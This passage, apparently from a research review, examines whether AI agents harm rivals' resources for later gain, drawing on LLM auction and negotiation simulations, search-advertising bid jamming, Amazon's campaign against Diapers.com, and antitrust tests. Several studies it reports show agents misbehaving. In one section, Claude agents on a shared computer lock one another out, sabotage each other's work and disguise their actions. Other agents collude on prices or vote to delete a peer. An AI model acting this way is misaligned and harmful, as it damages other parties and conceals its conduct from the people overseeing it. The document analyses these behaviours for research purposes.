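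Gemini 3 Flash kept cards in this way in 26.5% of the auctions it held, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 31.3%, so strong players often paid their rivals. The game logs contain every bid, so someone could count how often the highest bidder had no use for the card and check whether strong models made such bids more often.

Strong play involved taking advantage of rivals who were already poor. Gemini 3 Flash offered worthless piles to opponents with no money and more than 500 coins to rich ones when valuable animals were at stake. It evidently benefited from a rival's poverty, which is one of the conditions for strategic harm, but the results don't show that it tried to make anyone poor. One of the simple programs was written to exploit poor opponents and avoid enriching rich ones. It finished eighth of ten, though its cautious spending may explain the low rank.

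### Bidding for water

*ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment, added the possibility that players could die and leave the game for good. GPT-4 played all five residents of a town during a 20-day drought. Each day the residents submit sealed bids for water. They need between 8 and 12 units each, earn between $70 and $120 a day, and keep whatever they don't spend. The first day without water costs 1 health point, the second in a row costs 2, and so on. Health is capped at 10 points, so nobody survives four days in a row without water.

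Each death leaves more water for the survivors. In the harshest version, the town gets an average of 15 units of water a day and its residents need 50, so supply covers 30% of demand. If the two poorest residents die, the other three need 33 units and supply covers 45%. The games that started with the least water ended with relatively more of it per survivor. In the harshest version, when the researchers gave the agents no personalities, the two poorest residents each survived only one game in ten. The lowest winning bid rose quickly and began to fall after about ten days, as one would expect if fewer residents were left to bid.

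After each auction, the game announced everyone's savings, health and days without water, so a rich resident could pick out a neighbour who would die without water the next day. But a winning bid also gave the bidder water it needed, so we can't tell from the bids whether anyone wanted a rival to die. In one round that the researchers quote, a resident called Eric bid $300 and a neighbour died that day. Eric's only stated reason was that his own health was down to 1.

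A more revealing case would be a resident in perfect health who drank the day before and outbids someone who has one last chance to get water. Mao and colleagues don't analyse such bids separately. Another test would be to replace anyone who dies with a new resident who has the same needs. Residents would then have no reason to bid high just to reduce the competition.

Ten people who later judged the agents also played the game, and their survival rates and bids followed patterns similar to the agents'. The judges noticed that the agents tended to save for later auctions, while they themselves had concentrated on winning the current one. Ten players and a model from 2023 are weak evidence of how people and current models compare.

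### When a stronger negotiator takes more

Capable models can leave weaker ones worse off simply by negotiating better. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had over 30 models play more than 5,000 games in which they divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to share the cost of public projects. The researchers rated each model's capability mainly by its score on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

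More capable models increased the players' total value but also took more from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably get it a better deal. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that, at high levels of competition, greater capability did not bring steady gains either.

A Princeton undergraduate thesis from the same project, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash solution as the benchmark for taking too much in the item and treaty games. For public projects, it uses a rule under which each player pays according to how much it benefits. It found the clearest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, but Zhang and colleagues later found that treaty bargaining was more robust to gaps in capability than the other two games. It is therefore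 not yet clear which kinds of negotiation protect a weaker agent.

Some of the weaker side's losses come from its own decisions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, the weakest group of models accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal about ten times as often as the stronger groups did. A strong agent can gain from such a partner just by making an offer that the partner should refuse. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o could match people's results, but specially built statistical agents beat both.

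A larger share of one deal counts as strategic harm across rounds only if the weaker agent's loss carries over and makes that agent easier to beat next time. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a surplus of 100 and disagreement points of 20, a stronger negotiator gets 65 instead of 50. If the two agents meet again on the same terms, it gets 65 again because it negotiates better, not because it won more the first time.

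When resources carry over between rounds, taking so much can be unwise. Suppose two agents split 100 a round, and the weaker one needs 40 to cover its costs and has 20 in reserve. If the stronger agent takes 65, the weaker one loses 5 a round and fails after four rounds, and the stronger agent gets 20 a round from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth about 355 to the stronger agent. Taking 60, which lets the weaker agent break even, is worth 600. A model that takes the most in single negotiations could therefore do badly in a series of them, unless it learns to take less.

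### Sabotage on a shared computer

The most openly destructive behaviour came from agents that had no budgets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Their instructions were incompatible because only one version could run in the end.

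The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of the computer, shut down one another's work, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In some of those, one agent had locked the others out before it relented, so the high truce rate doesn't mean the model avoided harm.

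There were no separate later rounds, but an agent could still benefit later from locking out a rival, because the rival could not undo the agent's work for the rest of the episode. Access was therefore a resource that carried over, and taking it away comes closer to the definition of strategic harm than anything in the bidding games.

Still, self-defence explains many of these acts, since each agent believed it was under attack. Another run could test this by restoring everyone's access every half hour and telling the agents from the start that their instructions conflict. Agents that were defending themselves should then calm down once they understood the situation. Anthropic found that the peaceful episodes often went this way, with agents recognising the conflict, cleaning up and asking a person to decide.

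Agents left one another alone when they could all profit by doing so. Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product at identical costs. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices exactly by watching a public list. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". These results fit the vending arithmetic for sellers with identical costs.

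Agents can also make a shared resource unusable without targeting a rival. In another test, agents that had no way to coordinate flooded a job queue with repeated requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Every agent lost the use of the queue, including those that caused the problem.

Agents have also voted to remove a peer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where proposals, which can include deleting an agent, pass with a 70% vote. In a later version, agents voted to "kill" another agent after accepting false information without checking it, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). Barkley mentions no later gain for the voters.

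### What each design can detect

An experiment can show strategic harm only if resources carry over between rounds, and it can show predation only if exit is permanent. Its design must also let researchers distinguish losses caused by a rival's plan from losses caused by the victim's own mistakes.

| Experiment | What carries over | Can a rival disappear for good? | Does it separate strategic harm from poor play? |
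| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues: computer time | Credits, until the task ends | No, a worker that runs out of time returns for the next task | Partly: it records private reasoning but has no category for draining |
| Müller and Müller: card game | Money, for the whole game | No | It measures poor play in detail but not harm |
| Mao and colleagues: water | Money and health, for 20 days | Yes, through death | No, because a bid that deprives a rival also saves the bidder |
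| Zhang and colleagues: negotiation | Nothing in its main measure, the split of each deal | Not among its measures | Partly: it compares each split with a fair one, but a weak player may simply have accepted a bad offer |
| Anthropic: shared computer | Access, for up to four hours | Yes, through lockout, though some agents reversed it | No, because self-defence explains the same acts |
| Akkil and colleagues: simulated town | Resources that shrink unless agents maintain them | Yes, through a vote | No, because false information can sway a vote |

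The water game has the features needed to test for strategic harm, but a player there cannot harm a rival without also helping itself. Adding an option to give up some payoff solely to harm a rival would separate the two. In *neuralFOMO* and the ten-round group game, models did give up some of their own payoff to lower others', but retaliation or punishment could explain those choices. Neither study therefore shows that a model will make this sacrifice to weaken a rival and gain an advantage in a later round.

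The two-item auction suggests a way to test this. Suppose only the last item remains, A has 10, B has 6 and both want it, so A will win and pay 6. Before the sale, A may pay 1 to destroy 3 of B's money, as often as it likes. The tests that tell strategic bidders from spiteful ones then give exact predictions for an agent that harms B only for later gain:

- In the basic version, it pays twice. B then has nothing, and A gets the item for a total cost of 2 instead of 6.
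- If the experimenter refills B's budget before the sale, it never pays.
- If a third bidder has 3 to spend, it pays once, because that bidder keeps the price at 3 however poor B becomes.
- If the option appears only after the sale, it never pays.

A spiteful agent would have reason to pay in all four versions, while a confused agent's choices would probably not vary systematically with the rules. Experimenters could also give people the same choices, and the price of harm already matches the one in Watson and colleagues' online game.

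## Evidence from real markets and the law

Every day, search engines run auctions in which one advertiser can drain another's money. When someone searches for "inkjet", the advertisers' standing bids determine whose links appear and in what order. In the usual format, the generalised second-price auction, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser just below it each time someone clicks on its link. Each bid therefore sets both the bidder's own position and the price per click for the advertiser just above it.

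### Raising a competitor's price for nothing

Suppose three advertisers bid 100, 50 and 10 cents. The leader pays 50 cents a click and the second advertiser pays 10. The second would keep its place and still pay 10 at any bid from 11 to 99, so by bidding 99 it can almost double the leader's costs without paying more itself. *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions* (Zhou and Lukose, 2006) calls this vindictive bidding. Like the spiteful bidder of Aradhye and colleagues, the vindictive bidder harms a competitor only when doing so costs it nothing.

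They also suggest a business reason for doing it. Advertisers have budgets, and when one runs out of money, the next can take the top position at the third bidder's price. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the second brings 50. A click is worth 100 cents to the leader and 50 cents to the second advertiser. The leader has a daily budget of $24, and the second advertiser has been bidding 20 cents a click. At that price, the leader spends $20 and stays on top all day.

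If the second advertiser raises its bid to 32, the leader runs out of money after 75 clicks, three quarters of the way through the day. The second advertiser then has the top position to itself at 10 cents a click, and its daily profit rises from $20 to $25. The leader's profit falls from $80 to $51, but it keeps the top position because it would make only $45 in second place.

Bidding too high would backfire. If the second advertiser bids 99, the leader can drop to 98, and the second advertiser then wins the top spot and pays 98 cents for clicks worth 50. Zhou and Lukose consider two such advertisers with no budget limits, who undercut each other by a cent at a time until they stop at 56 and 55. The leader then makes $45 a day, as much as it could in second place. Retaliation therefore limits the lasting damage to 5 cents a click if the second bid would otherwise have been 50, and to 35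 cents if it would have been 20.

Zhou and Lukose prove that when two neighbouring advertisers are vindictive towards each other, their bids in any equilibrium are one cent apart. With only one such pair, an equilibrium in which everyone sticks to a single bid always exists. With three or more mutually vindictive advertisers, there may be none. In their example, three advertisers value a click at 30 cents, the fourth-highest bid is 10 cents, and the second and third positions bring 80% and 50% as many clicks as the first. The lowest of the three vindictive bids would have to be at least 20 cents to stop the middle advertiser from jumping to the top, and at most 17.5 cents to stop it from dropping to third. No bid meets both conditions, so the bidding never settles.

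### One-cent gaps and early bidding software

Zhou and Lukose collected the top seven bids on 55 keywords related to "inkjet" from Overture, a search-advertising company owned by Yahoo that published its bids. About 40% of neighbouring bids were equal or one cent apart, although the second-highest bid averaged $1.67. So many tiny gaps are unlikely to be chance, but bids from a single point in time don't show which advertiser changed its bid. The lower advertiser may have raised its bid to hurt the higher one, or the higher one may have lowered its bid to protect itself.

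Advertisers certainly used the tactic. Zhou and Lukose mention bid-management software with a rule called Gap Jammer, and Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, write that marketing experts commonly recommended bidding a cent below a competitor and that advertisers widely did so. This is better evidence of intent than the gaps are, because the rule has little other purpose, but it doesn't show how often a jammed competitor ran out of money.

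Bidding software can also produce one-cent gaps when no one intends harm. In 2002 and 2003 Overture charged advertisers their own bids, and some used an "autobidder" that raised a bid by a cent whenever a competitor overtook it. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Edelman) studied a year of bids in Overture's 1,000 top markets. Two autobidders pushed each other's bids up until one reached its limit and dropped back to just above the third bidder. The other then lowered its bid too, and both bids began rising again.

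The autobidders were competing for the top position. In this format, a second-placed advertiser that raised its bid also paid more, so jamming a competitor was expensive. The cycles probably cost Overture money too. Ostrovsky and Edelman estimate that an auction designed to reward truthful bids would have raised at least 7% more revenue from popular keywords.

Frequent changes continued after the search engines moved to second-price formats. In spring 2005, Ostrovsky and Edelman checked ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes and found that the top advertiser typically kept its place for only 14 minutes. They could see rankings but not bids, so they could not tell jamming from ordinary competition. Zhang and Feng found bidding cycles in records from Yahoo, during its first-price period, and from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which used a second-price format. In their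 model, cycles arise between advertisers that care only about their own profit, so a cycle isn't evidence of strategic harm.

### What later formats and budget pacing changed

The move to second-price auctions made jamming free, but other changes made it harder to do accurately. Google ranks advertisements by quality as well as bid and does not publish competitors' bids, so a jammer has to find by trial how high it can bid without overtaking the leader, and it risks winning the position. In 2019 Google's exchange for display advertising went back to charging winners their own bids, so a losing bid no longer sets the winner's price. The winner can still learn from a losing bid to bid more next time.

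Many advertisers now let software spread their budget over the day. Whether this protects them from jamming depends on how the software saves money. In the $24 example, software that skips a quarter of the auctions leaves the leader no better off, because the jammer still gets the top position a quarter of the time. Software that lowers the leader's bid works much better. The bid hovers around 32 cents, and whenever it dips below the jammer's, the jammer pays about that much per click for the top position. The jammer then makes about $18 a day, less than the $20 it made before it started jamming. This fits the guarantee that Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues proved for pacing by bid adjustment.

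Theory still predicts that some advertisers will bid to exhaust others' budgets. *Keyword Search Advertising and Limited Budgets* (2015) finds that in second-price auctions with budgets, advertisers may bid the highest possible amount, even above what a click is worth to them, to eliminate a competitor with a small budget sooner. Bidding this way can also lower their advertising costs, so it would be hard to infer the motive from the bids.

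In an American lawsuit, WickFire and TriMax, two companies that advertised online for merchants, each accused the other of running up its costs on Google. According to a 2021 decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, TriMax alleged that WickFire placed advertisements directly below TriMax's and bid aggressively until TriMax could no longer compete. TriMax called this predatory bidding and sued for interference with its contracts, but lost. WickFire's press release quotes the judges as seeing "nothing to indicate" that the company's practices were illegal or tortious.

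WickFire accused TriMax of a cruder method, clicking on WickFire's advertisements with no intention of buying anything. According to *Catching Up On Some Recent Click Fraud Rulings* on Eric Goldman's blog, such click fraud is meant to exhaust a competitor's budget and then win the bidding. A jury awarded WickFire $2.3 million, but the appeals court reversed the judgment. According to 600 Camp's *Click here for tortious interference* (2021), WickFire had shown a financial loss but not that anyone had broken a contract with it. A company can therefore lose money to either method without having a valid claim, at least under Texas contract-interference law.

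### Amazon and Diapers.com

The best-documented retail case involves Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, which sold baby products online. Staff of the House Judiciary Committee obtained Amazon's internal documents and published their findings in a 2020 report on digital markets. The documents establish the following sequence:

- In February 2009, an Amazon executive called Diapers.com the company's "#1 short term competitor" and wanted to match its prices "no matter what the cost".
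- In May 2009, an executive proposed to stop Diapers.com from buying advertisements on Amazon's site, or to charge it more for them.
- In April 2010, Amazon was willing to lose $200 million in one month on diapers and related products.
- In June 2010, its "plan to win" against Diapers.com included setting the lowest diaper prices, as well as matching the competitor's.
- Later that year, it offered parents 30% cash back on diapers and a free year of its Prime membership. An executive wrote that Quidsi already expected heavy losses and that "this will make it worse".
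- In November 2010, Amazon bought Quidsi for about $545 million. It closed Diapers.com in 2017, citing poor profitability.

Software did some of Amazon's price matching. Brad Stone's 2013 history of the company, *The Everything Store*, describes how Quidsi's executives changed their own prices as an experiment and saw Amazon's prices follow. Amazon's programs monitored competitors' prices, but people chose to target Quidsi and accepted the losses.

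These documents show a plan to weaken a named rival, but the motive is still in dispute. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, testified that the company only ever followed Diapers.com's prices, which is hard to reconcile with the June 2010 plan. He also said he did not recall how much Amazon had been willing to lose, GeekWire reported.

Amazon also had a reason to sell diapers cheaply that didn't depend on Quidsi's fate. New customers whose first order included diapers spent $292 in their first year, compared with $91 for the average new customer. The difference is revenue rather than profit, but it means Amazon might have accepted losses on diapers even if it expected Quidsi to survive. Amazon also matched the prices of a baby-formula seller that charged 15–20% less than Amazon's cost, although it suspected that seller of dealing in stolen goods. So Amazon didn't match below-cost prices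 only when it wanted to buy the competitor.

Amazon's losses on diapers are better documented than any later recoupment. Bloomberg's *Amazon Emails Show Effort to Weaken Diapers.com Before Buying It* reports that Representative Mary Gay Scanlon accused Amazon of raising diaper prices once its competitor was gone. *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counters that Amazon had little room to charge more because parents can buy diapers in ordinary shops and new online retailers can enter easily.

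Amazon may instead have gained through a lower purchase price, the possibility that McGee doubted. Stone reports that Quidsi's founders turned down Amazon's first approach, and that Amazon then cut its prices by up to 30%. But $200 million is 37% of what Amazon eventually paid, so Amazon would have needed a large discount to recover even one month of such losses. Nobody knows what Quidsi would have sold for without the price war. The Federal Trade Commission examined the purchase and did not challenge it, so no court weighed the evidence.

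### What a court asks

In the United States, the leading case is *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). A maker of cheap cigarettes accused a larger competitor of selling below cost to force it to raise its prices. The Supreme Court set two requirements for such claims.

1. The competitor's prices must be below an appropriate measure of its costs. The Court did not choose the measure. Lower courts have often used average variable cost, which covers the expenses that rise with output, such as materials.
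2. The competitor must have a dangerous probability of recouping what it lost. (In claims about price discrimination, a reasonable prospect is enough.) The plaintiff therefore has to show that the victim would probably give way, and that prices would then stay high enough for long enough to repay the losses.

The plaintiff lost on the second point. There was enough evidence that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months, but the company had only about 12% of the cigarette market and could recoup its losses only if its larger competitors also kept prices up.

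The European test for predatory pricing comes from *AKZO v Commission* (1991), in which a chemicals company had threatened a smaller British competitor with price cuts on flour additives unless it left the plastics business. The test applies only to dominant firms. The court presumes an abuse if the firm's price is below average variable cost. A price between average variable cost and average total cost, which includes overheads, is abusive if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The authorities don't have to prove that the firm could later recover its losses.

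Take a dominant firm with an average variable cost of 6 and an average total cost of 8.

| Price | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Unlawful if recoupment is sufficiently likely | Presumed abusive |
| 7 | Usually lawful where the court uses average variable cost | Abusive if part of a plan to eliminate a competitor |
| 8.50 | Lawful | Lawful, with rare exceptions |

Several kinds of strategic harm pass both tests. The trained firms in *Algorithmic Predation* drove rivals out without selling at a loss, so they would be safe under the test in the bottom row. An advertiser that jams a competitor's bid sells nothing below cost and pays no more for its own clicks.

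Raising rivals' costs also falls outside a test that looks only at the firm's own prices. Amazon bought Kiva, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012. Kiva's customers included Gap, Staples and Walgreens, and many of its customers had spent $4–6 million per warehouse to use its system. Kiva had promised to keep supplying them, but in 2015 Amazon announced that it would stop serving other firms. Other parts of competition law, such as the rules on refusing to supply, can sometimes apply to such conduct, though plaintiffs find those claims difficult too. Amazon could also have had a good reason to keep the robots for its own warehouses.

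A firm that cuts prices in one market may recoup its losses in another. Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger (2022), in *Predation as a Leveraging Abuse*, argue that economic theory has long allowed for this, but they know of only two cases decided on that basis, Napp in Britain and Qualcomm in the EU. Napp sold a morphine drug very cheaply to hospitals, and family doctors then kept prescribing it at a much higher price. A court that asked only whether Amazon could later raise the price of diapers would miss any profit from the other things parents bought.

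An agent with a small market share can ruin an even smaller competitor, but it would rarely be dominant under European competition law or have much chance of recouping its losses through higher market-wide prices. The same is true of bidders who meet in a short series of auctions.

### Does software make predation cheaper?

Courts have doubted predation claims for roughly the reasons that McGee gave. Leslie argues in *Predatory Pricing Algorithms* that software weakens those reasons. A predator can use it to commit to a price war in ways that a person can't, and to offer below-cost prices only to its rivals' customers. Software also gives the predator new ways to recoup its losses, such as locking customers in.

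Targeting can greatly reduce the profit a firm sacrifices to drive out a rival. Suppose a firm serves 75 customers and its rival 25, both at a price of 10, and each unit costs the firm 8. If the firm cuts its price to 7 for everybody and takes the whole market, it loses 100 a round instead of earning 150, a sacrifice of 250. If it offers 7 only to the rival's 25 customers, it loses 25 on them and still earns 150 on its own, a sacrifice of 25. Once the rival has gone, the firm earns an extra 50 a round from those 25 customers at the old price. It therefore recoups one round of untargeted predation in five rounds, and one round of targeted predation in half a round.

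Targeting can also hide a price below cost. In the example, the average price of 9.25 is above the cost of 8, but the rival's customers pay only 7. Cheng and Nowag (2023), in *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion*, therefore ask which price a court should compare with cost. They also question the American recoupment requirement, arguing that if software makes the losses small enough, recoupment becomes so likely that proving it may serve no purpose in some cases.

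The main example is Uber's program Hell, which journalists exposed in 2017. Uber collected data on drivers available through a competitor's app, matched it with its own records to find drivers who worked for both companies, and offered them more rides and special bonuses. The drivers did not know why. The competitor could not tell which of its drivers to pay more, so it would have had to raise pay for all of them. For instance, if 200 of the competitor's 1,000 drivers also drove for Uber, a $50 bonus for each of the 200 would cost Uber $10,000, but the competitor would need $50,000 to match it.

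Uber's Hell program is good evidence that a large company can find and target the people its competitor depends on, in this case Lyft's drivers. It is much weaker evidence of predation, because Uber also gained directly from having more drivers. Lyft stayed in business.

Sceptics can accept the arithmetic but doubt that the tactic is common or that courts could identify it. Cheng and Nowag concede that critics may call their argument speculative, since it is unclear whether software can yet segment customers precisely. Customers can also defeat targeting by pretending to be a rival's customers. Leslie's point about commitment has the weakness already seen in the chain-store game, because whoever runs the program can replace it when losses mount.

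Zaslavsky and Helms (2023), in *A Sheep in Wolf's Clothing*, warn of mistaken findings of predation in claims against online platforms. Customers certainly gain while prices are low, but the later harm may never come, so a rule that deterred firms from cutting prices could leave customers worse off. On the evidence here, targeting weakens the old argument that predation costs too much to be rational, but that evidence doesn't show how often predation happens.

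### Rules for agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent rules on pricing software have mostly addressed collusion. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts pricing algorithms that several competitors share, but would not apply to a single firm using its own software to ruin a rival. Predation gets less attention, though the Canadian research centre CIRANO (2025) lists "granular predatory pricing" among the risks of algorithmic pricing and recommends better enforcement tools.

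Another new California law, AB 316, matters more for agents because a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new duty towards competitors, so the victim would still need a claim like the ones above. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate individuals for injury, damaged property or lost data and don't cover a competitor's lost profits.

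Existing law might also catch agents that did nothing wrong. A June 2026 column in Mint argues that the doctrine reaching AI agents "may reach too far". It starts from an experiment in which two language-model pricing agents had no way to communicate and no instruction to coordinate. Predation law has a related difficulty because the middle row of the European test depends on a plan. When an agent sets the prices, the plan may appear only in the agent's reasoning or its operator's instructions, or nowhere. A court would have to decide whether an operator who asked only for profit had planned what the agent did.

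No court, regulator or published study appears to have shown a deployed language-model agent harming a real competitor's resources for later gain. The evidence about such agents comes from simulations, and the cases above involve people or simpler software. The lack of a proven case is only weak reassurance, because few outsiders could detect one. Amazon's emails about Diapers.com, for example, dated from 2009 and 2010, but the public saw them only after Congress demanded them a decade later.

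### Data that would reveal it

Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that technical or economic tests can expose the strategy behind a firm's prices, because pricing algorithms follow predictable computational rules. Patterson is more pessimistic about proof in *Algorithmic Opacity & Exclusion in Antitrust Law*. The victim of an ordinary refusal to deal knows what happened, but a firm that falls in an online platform's search results often can't see the algorithm responsible. The two positions are compatible, since Sethi's tests are most useful to someone with access to the software. A language-model agent follows less predictable rules than a pricing algorithm, so investigators would need to run it many times in the same situation to learn its tendencies.

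The most useful record of a search auction would list every bid and its time, each advertiser's budget, and the price each advertiser paid. Investigators could check whether the second-placed bid follows the leader's bid up and down while the second advertiser's own price stays the same. They could also check whether the jamming stops when the leader's budget is too large to exhaust. Search engines hold these records, but an advertiser can see only that its own costs are rising.

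In pricing cases, investigators would need the offers made to each customer, because averages can hide losses on targeted customers. They would also need the firm's costs, the date its rival left and the prices afterwards. A later price rise alone would not prove that the firm had recouped its losses. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) shows that one firm with better pricing software can raise prices in a competitive market without collusion, even if no firm leaves the market.

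For a language-model agent, investigators should also ask for its instructions, its messages to suppliers and competitors, its reasoning logs, and any data it could see on the rival's finances. Records showing that the agent checked a rival's cash balance before each price cut, and stopped cutting when the balance recovered, would be much stronger evidence of strategic harm than low prices alone. Operators may delete such logs long before anyone sues.

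## Tests of countermeasures

Courts usually act years after a rival has left the market, if at all, but the people who run a marketplace or who train and instruct its agents can act sooner. A remedy can remove an agent's ability to harm a rival, its willingness to do so, the lasting effect of the damage, or the agent's later gain from it. Researchers have tested remedies mainly against collusion, cheating and accidental price wars, so the evidence on predation is mostly indirect.

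### Willingness: firms that refuse a price war

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market where five language-model firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 a unit, $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5% of its cash. It sets a price daily and decides how much stock to buy. About 30 customers arrive each day, compare some of the firms and buy from the cheapest of these. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market permanently.

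When customers compared three firms, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Each model had three runs, or 15 firms in all.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price as a multiple of unit cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivor then raised its price. Karten and colleagues attribute the collapse to a race in which each firm answered the others' price cuts. From outside it still looks like predation, and the predatory-incentive measure from *Algorithmic Predation* might well be positive for the survivor. But firms could see only some rivals' prices and not their cash, so they couldn't tell who was close to failing, and most of the firms in the race ruined themselves. The researchers don't report searching the firms'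 reasoning for plans to outlast the rest, so a few may have had such plans.

Firms could not wait out the race because the tax would use up their cash in about 51 days if they stopped trading, whereas a seller in Vending-Bench Arena could wait 250 days.

The researchers then told some firms to act as "stabilising firms". Their instructions were to keep the price above cost including overheads, not to follow competitors down, and to buy only the stock they expected to sell. Whether this worked depended on how many prices each customer saw:

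- With one price visible, three stabilising firms out of five cut bankruptcies to between 13% and 20%.
- With three visible, more than 80% of Gemini and GPT firms still failed when three of the five were stabilising. Gemini needed all five to bring the rate down to 7%.
- With all five visible, more than 65% of firms failed whichever model ran them, even when all five were stabilising.

The last result is surprising, since no firm in those markets was supposed to sell below cost. A likely reason is that the cheapest firm gets every customer even if its price is well above cost, while the others still have to pay overheads and tax despite selling nothing.

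Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, and made the market harder as the model improved by including fewer stabilising firms. The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Untrained competitors, none of which had survived before, survived 68% of the time. On a combined score for stability, fraud detection, firms' survival and profit, the trained model scored 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4.

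These results are limited evidence of a remedy for strategic harm. Training episodes lasted 32 days, and with the cash and costs above, a firm that did nothing would survive that long. The opponents were fixed copies of the untrained model, so they could not learn to exploit the trained one. Prices also settled near $2, although five firms sharing 30 customers equally would each need a price of only about $1.33 to cover stock and overheads, before tax. Customers therefore paid for much of the stability through higher prices.

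The right remedy depends on whether firms are racing to cut prices or one of them is planning to drive out a rival. A firm that won't follow prices down can calm a race, but a predator could take its customers for 51 days without risking a response. A rule that stops a survivor from raising its price after a rival leaves would keep a predator from recouping its losses, but in a race it could hold the last firm's price below cost until that firm failed too.

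Voluntary restraint is also hard to sustain. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, argue that an organisation whose agents limit their use of a shared resource soon loses out to others whose agents don't. They conclude that the shared rules have to enforce such limits. The same seems likely to apply to limits on harming a rival's resources.

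### Ability: bids that rivals cannot make more expensive

In the two-item auction, A drains B's budget by raising the price B pays. In *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) designed a method for sharing a resource, such as a scientific instrument, in which no agent can drain another's budget this way.

Each agent has a fair share α of the resource, and the shares add up to 1. Over *T* rounds it gets about α × *T* tokens. In each round it either stays out or bids one token, which it spends even if it loses. If several agents bid, the operator draws the winner at random, using probabilities fixed in advance. An agent's best plan is to bid in the rounds when it wants the resource most.

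The guarantee is a fraction of the agent's ideal payoff, which is what it would get if it could simply take its favourite rounds up to its fair share. Suppose A and B share an instrument for 1,000 rounds in the proportions of their old budgets, 10 to 6. A gets 625 tokens and B gets 375. If both bid, B wins with probability 0.625. The odds favour B because A's bids are more often uncontested. A stays out of 37.5% of rounds, so B's chance of winning when it bids is

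0.375 + 0.625 × 0.625 = 0.77.

B can expect to win about 287 of its 375 favourite rounds, which gives it 77% of its ideal payoff, and A also gets 77%. If A instead tries only to hurt B, B still gets 77%, because A can't make B spend more than one token per bid and was already bidding as often as its tokens allowed.

With more than two agents, the others can take turns blocking one agent. An agent with share α is then guaranteed at least ½ + α²/2 of its ideal payoff, whatever the others do. Five agents with equal shares, like the coding agents bidding for computer time, would each be guaranteed 52%, or 67% if everyone followed the recommended plan.

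This is a proof about a particular set-up, and no one appears to have tried it with language models. It assumes that:

- An agent's need for the resource varies independently from round to round, and rivals can't predict it. If A knew exactly when B would bid, it could contest all 375 of those rounds, and B would win only 234.
- Payoffs add up, so losing three rounds in a row is no worse than losing three scattered ones.
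- The series is long. To avoid running out through bad luck, an agent with a 20% share needs about 45% more tokens than its share in 1,000 rounds, but only 6% more in 100,000.

Tokens must also have no value elsewhere, so the method suits laboratories sharing a machine better than companies competing for customers.

Predictable bidding is a weakness even with ordinary auction rules. In *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025), agents bid any amount of artificial money and the winner pays its bid. An agent that always bids the same amount can guarantee itself at most half its ideal payoff, because rivals know exactly how much to bid to beat it. Choosing the bid at random from a suitable range raises the guarantee to 59%.

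Hiding a budget offers less protection. In theory it could halve B's losses, but the well-practised firms in *Algorithmic Predation* drove rivals out without seeing how weak those rivals were.

An agent that hides its balance still has to convince others that it can pay. Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that an agent has enough money, which don't reveal its balance. The platform would need to limit requests for these proofs, because a rival that could ask about any amount could work out any whole-number balance up to 1,000 from ten yes-or-no answers.

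### Carry-over: refilled budgets and rescued firms

Topping up a bidder's budget between sales removes a rival's reason to drain it. Results from the apple-gathering game give this some indirect support, but nobody has compared refilled and unrefilled budgets among language-model bidders.

Refills can hurt the bidder they are meant to protect. If A starts each of two sales with 10 and B with 6, and both want both items, A wins each one for 6. Without refills, A would have only 4 left after the first sale, so B would win the second item for 4. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues avoid this problem for tokens by limiting how many bids an agent may have made by each point in the series. This prevents agents from spending most of their tokens early, and the guarantee holds throughout the series instead of only at the end.

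The evidence for bankruptcy protection is also theoretical, and in the bargaining example it worked only if the insurer acted quickly. In the price race in *Agent Bazaar*, such insurance would probably keep the race going at the insurer's expense.

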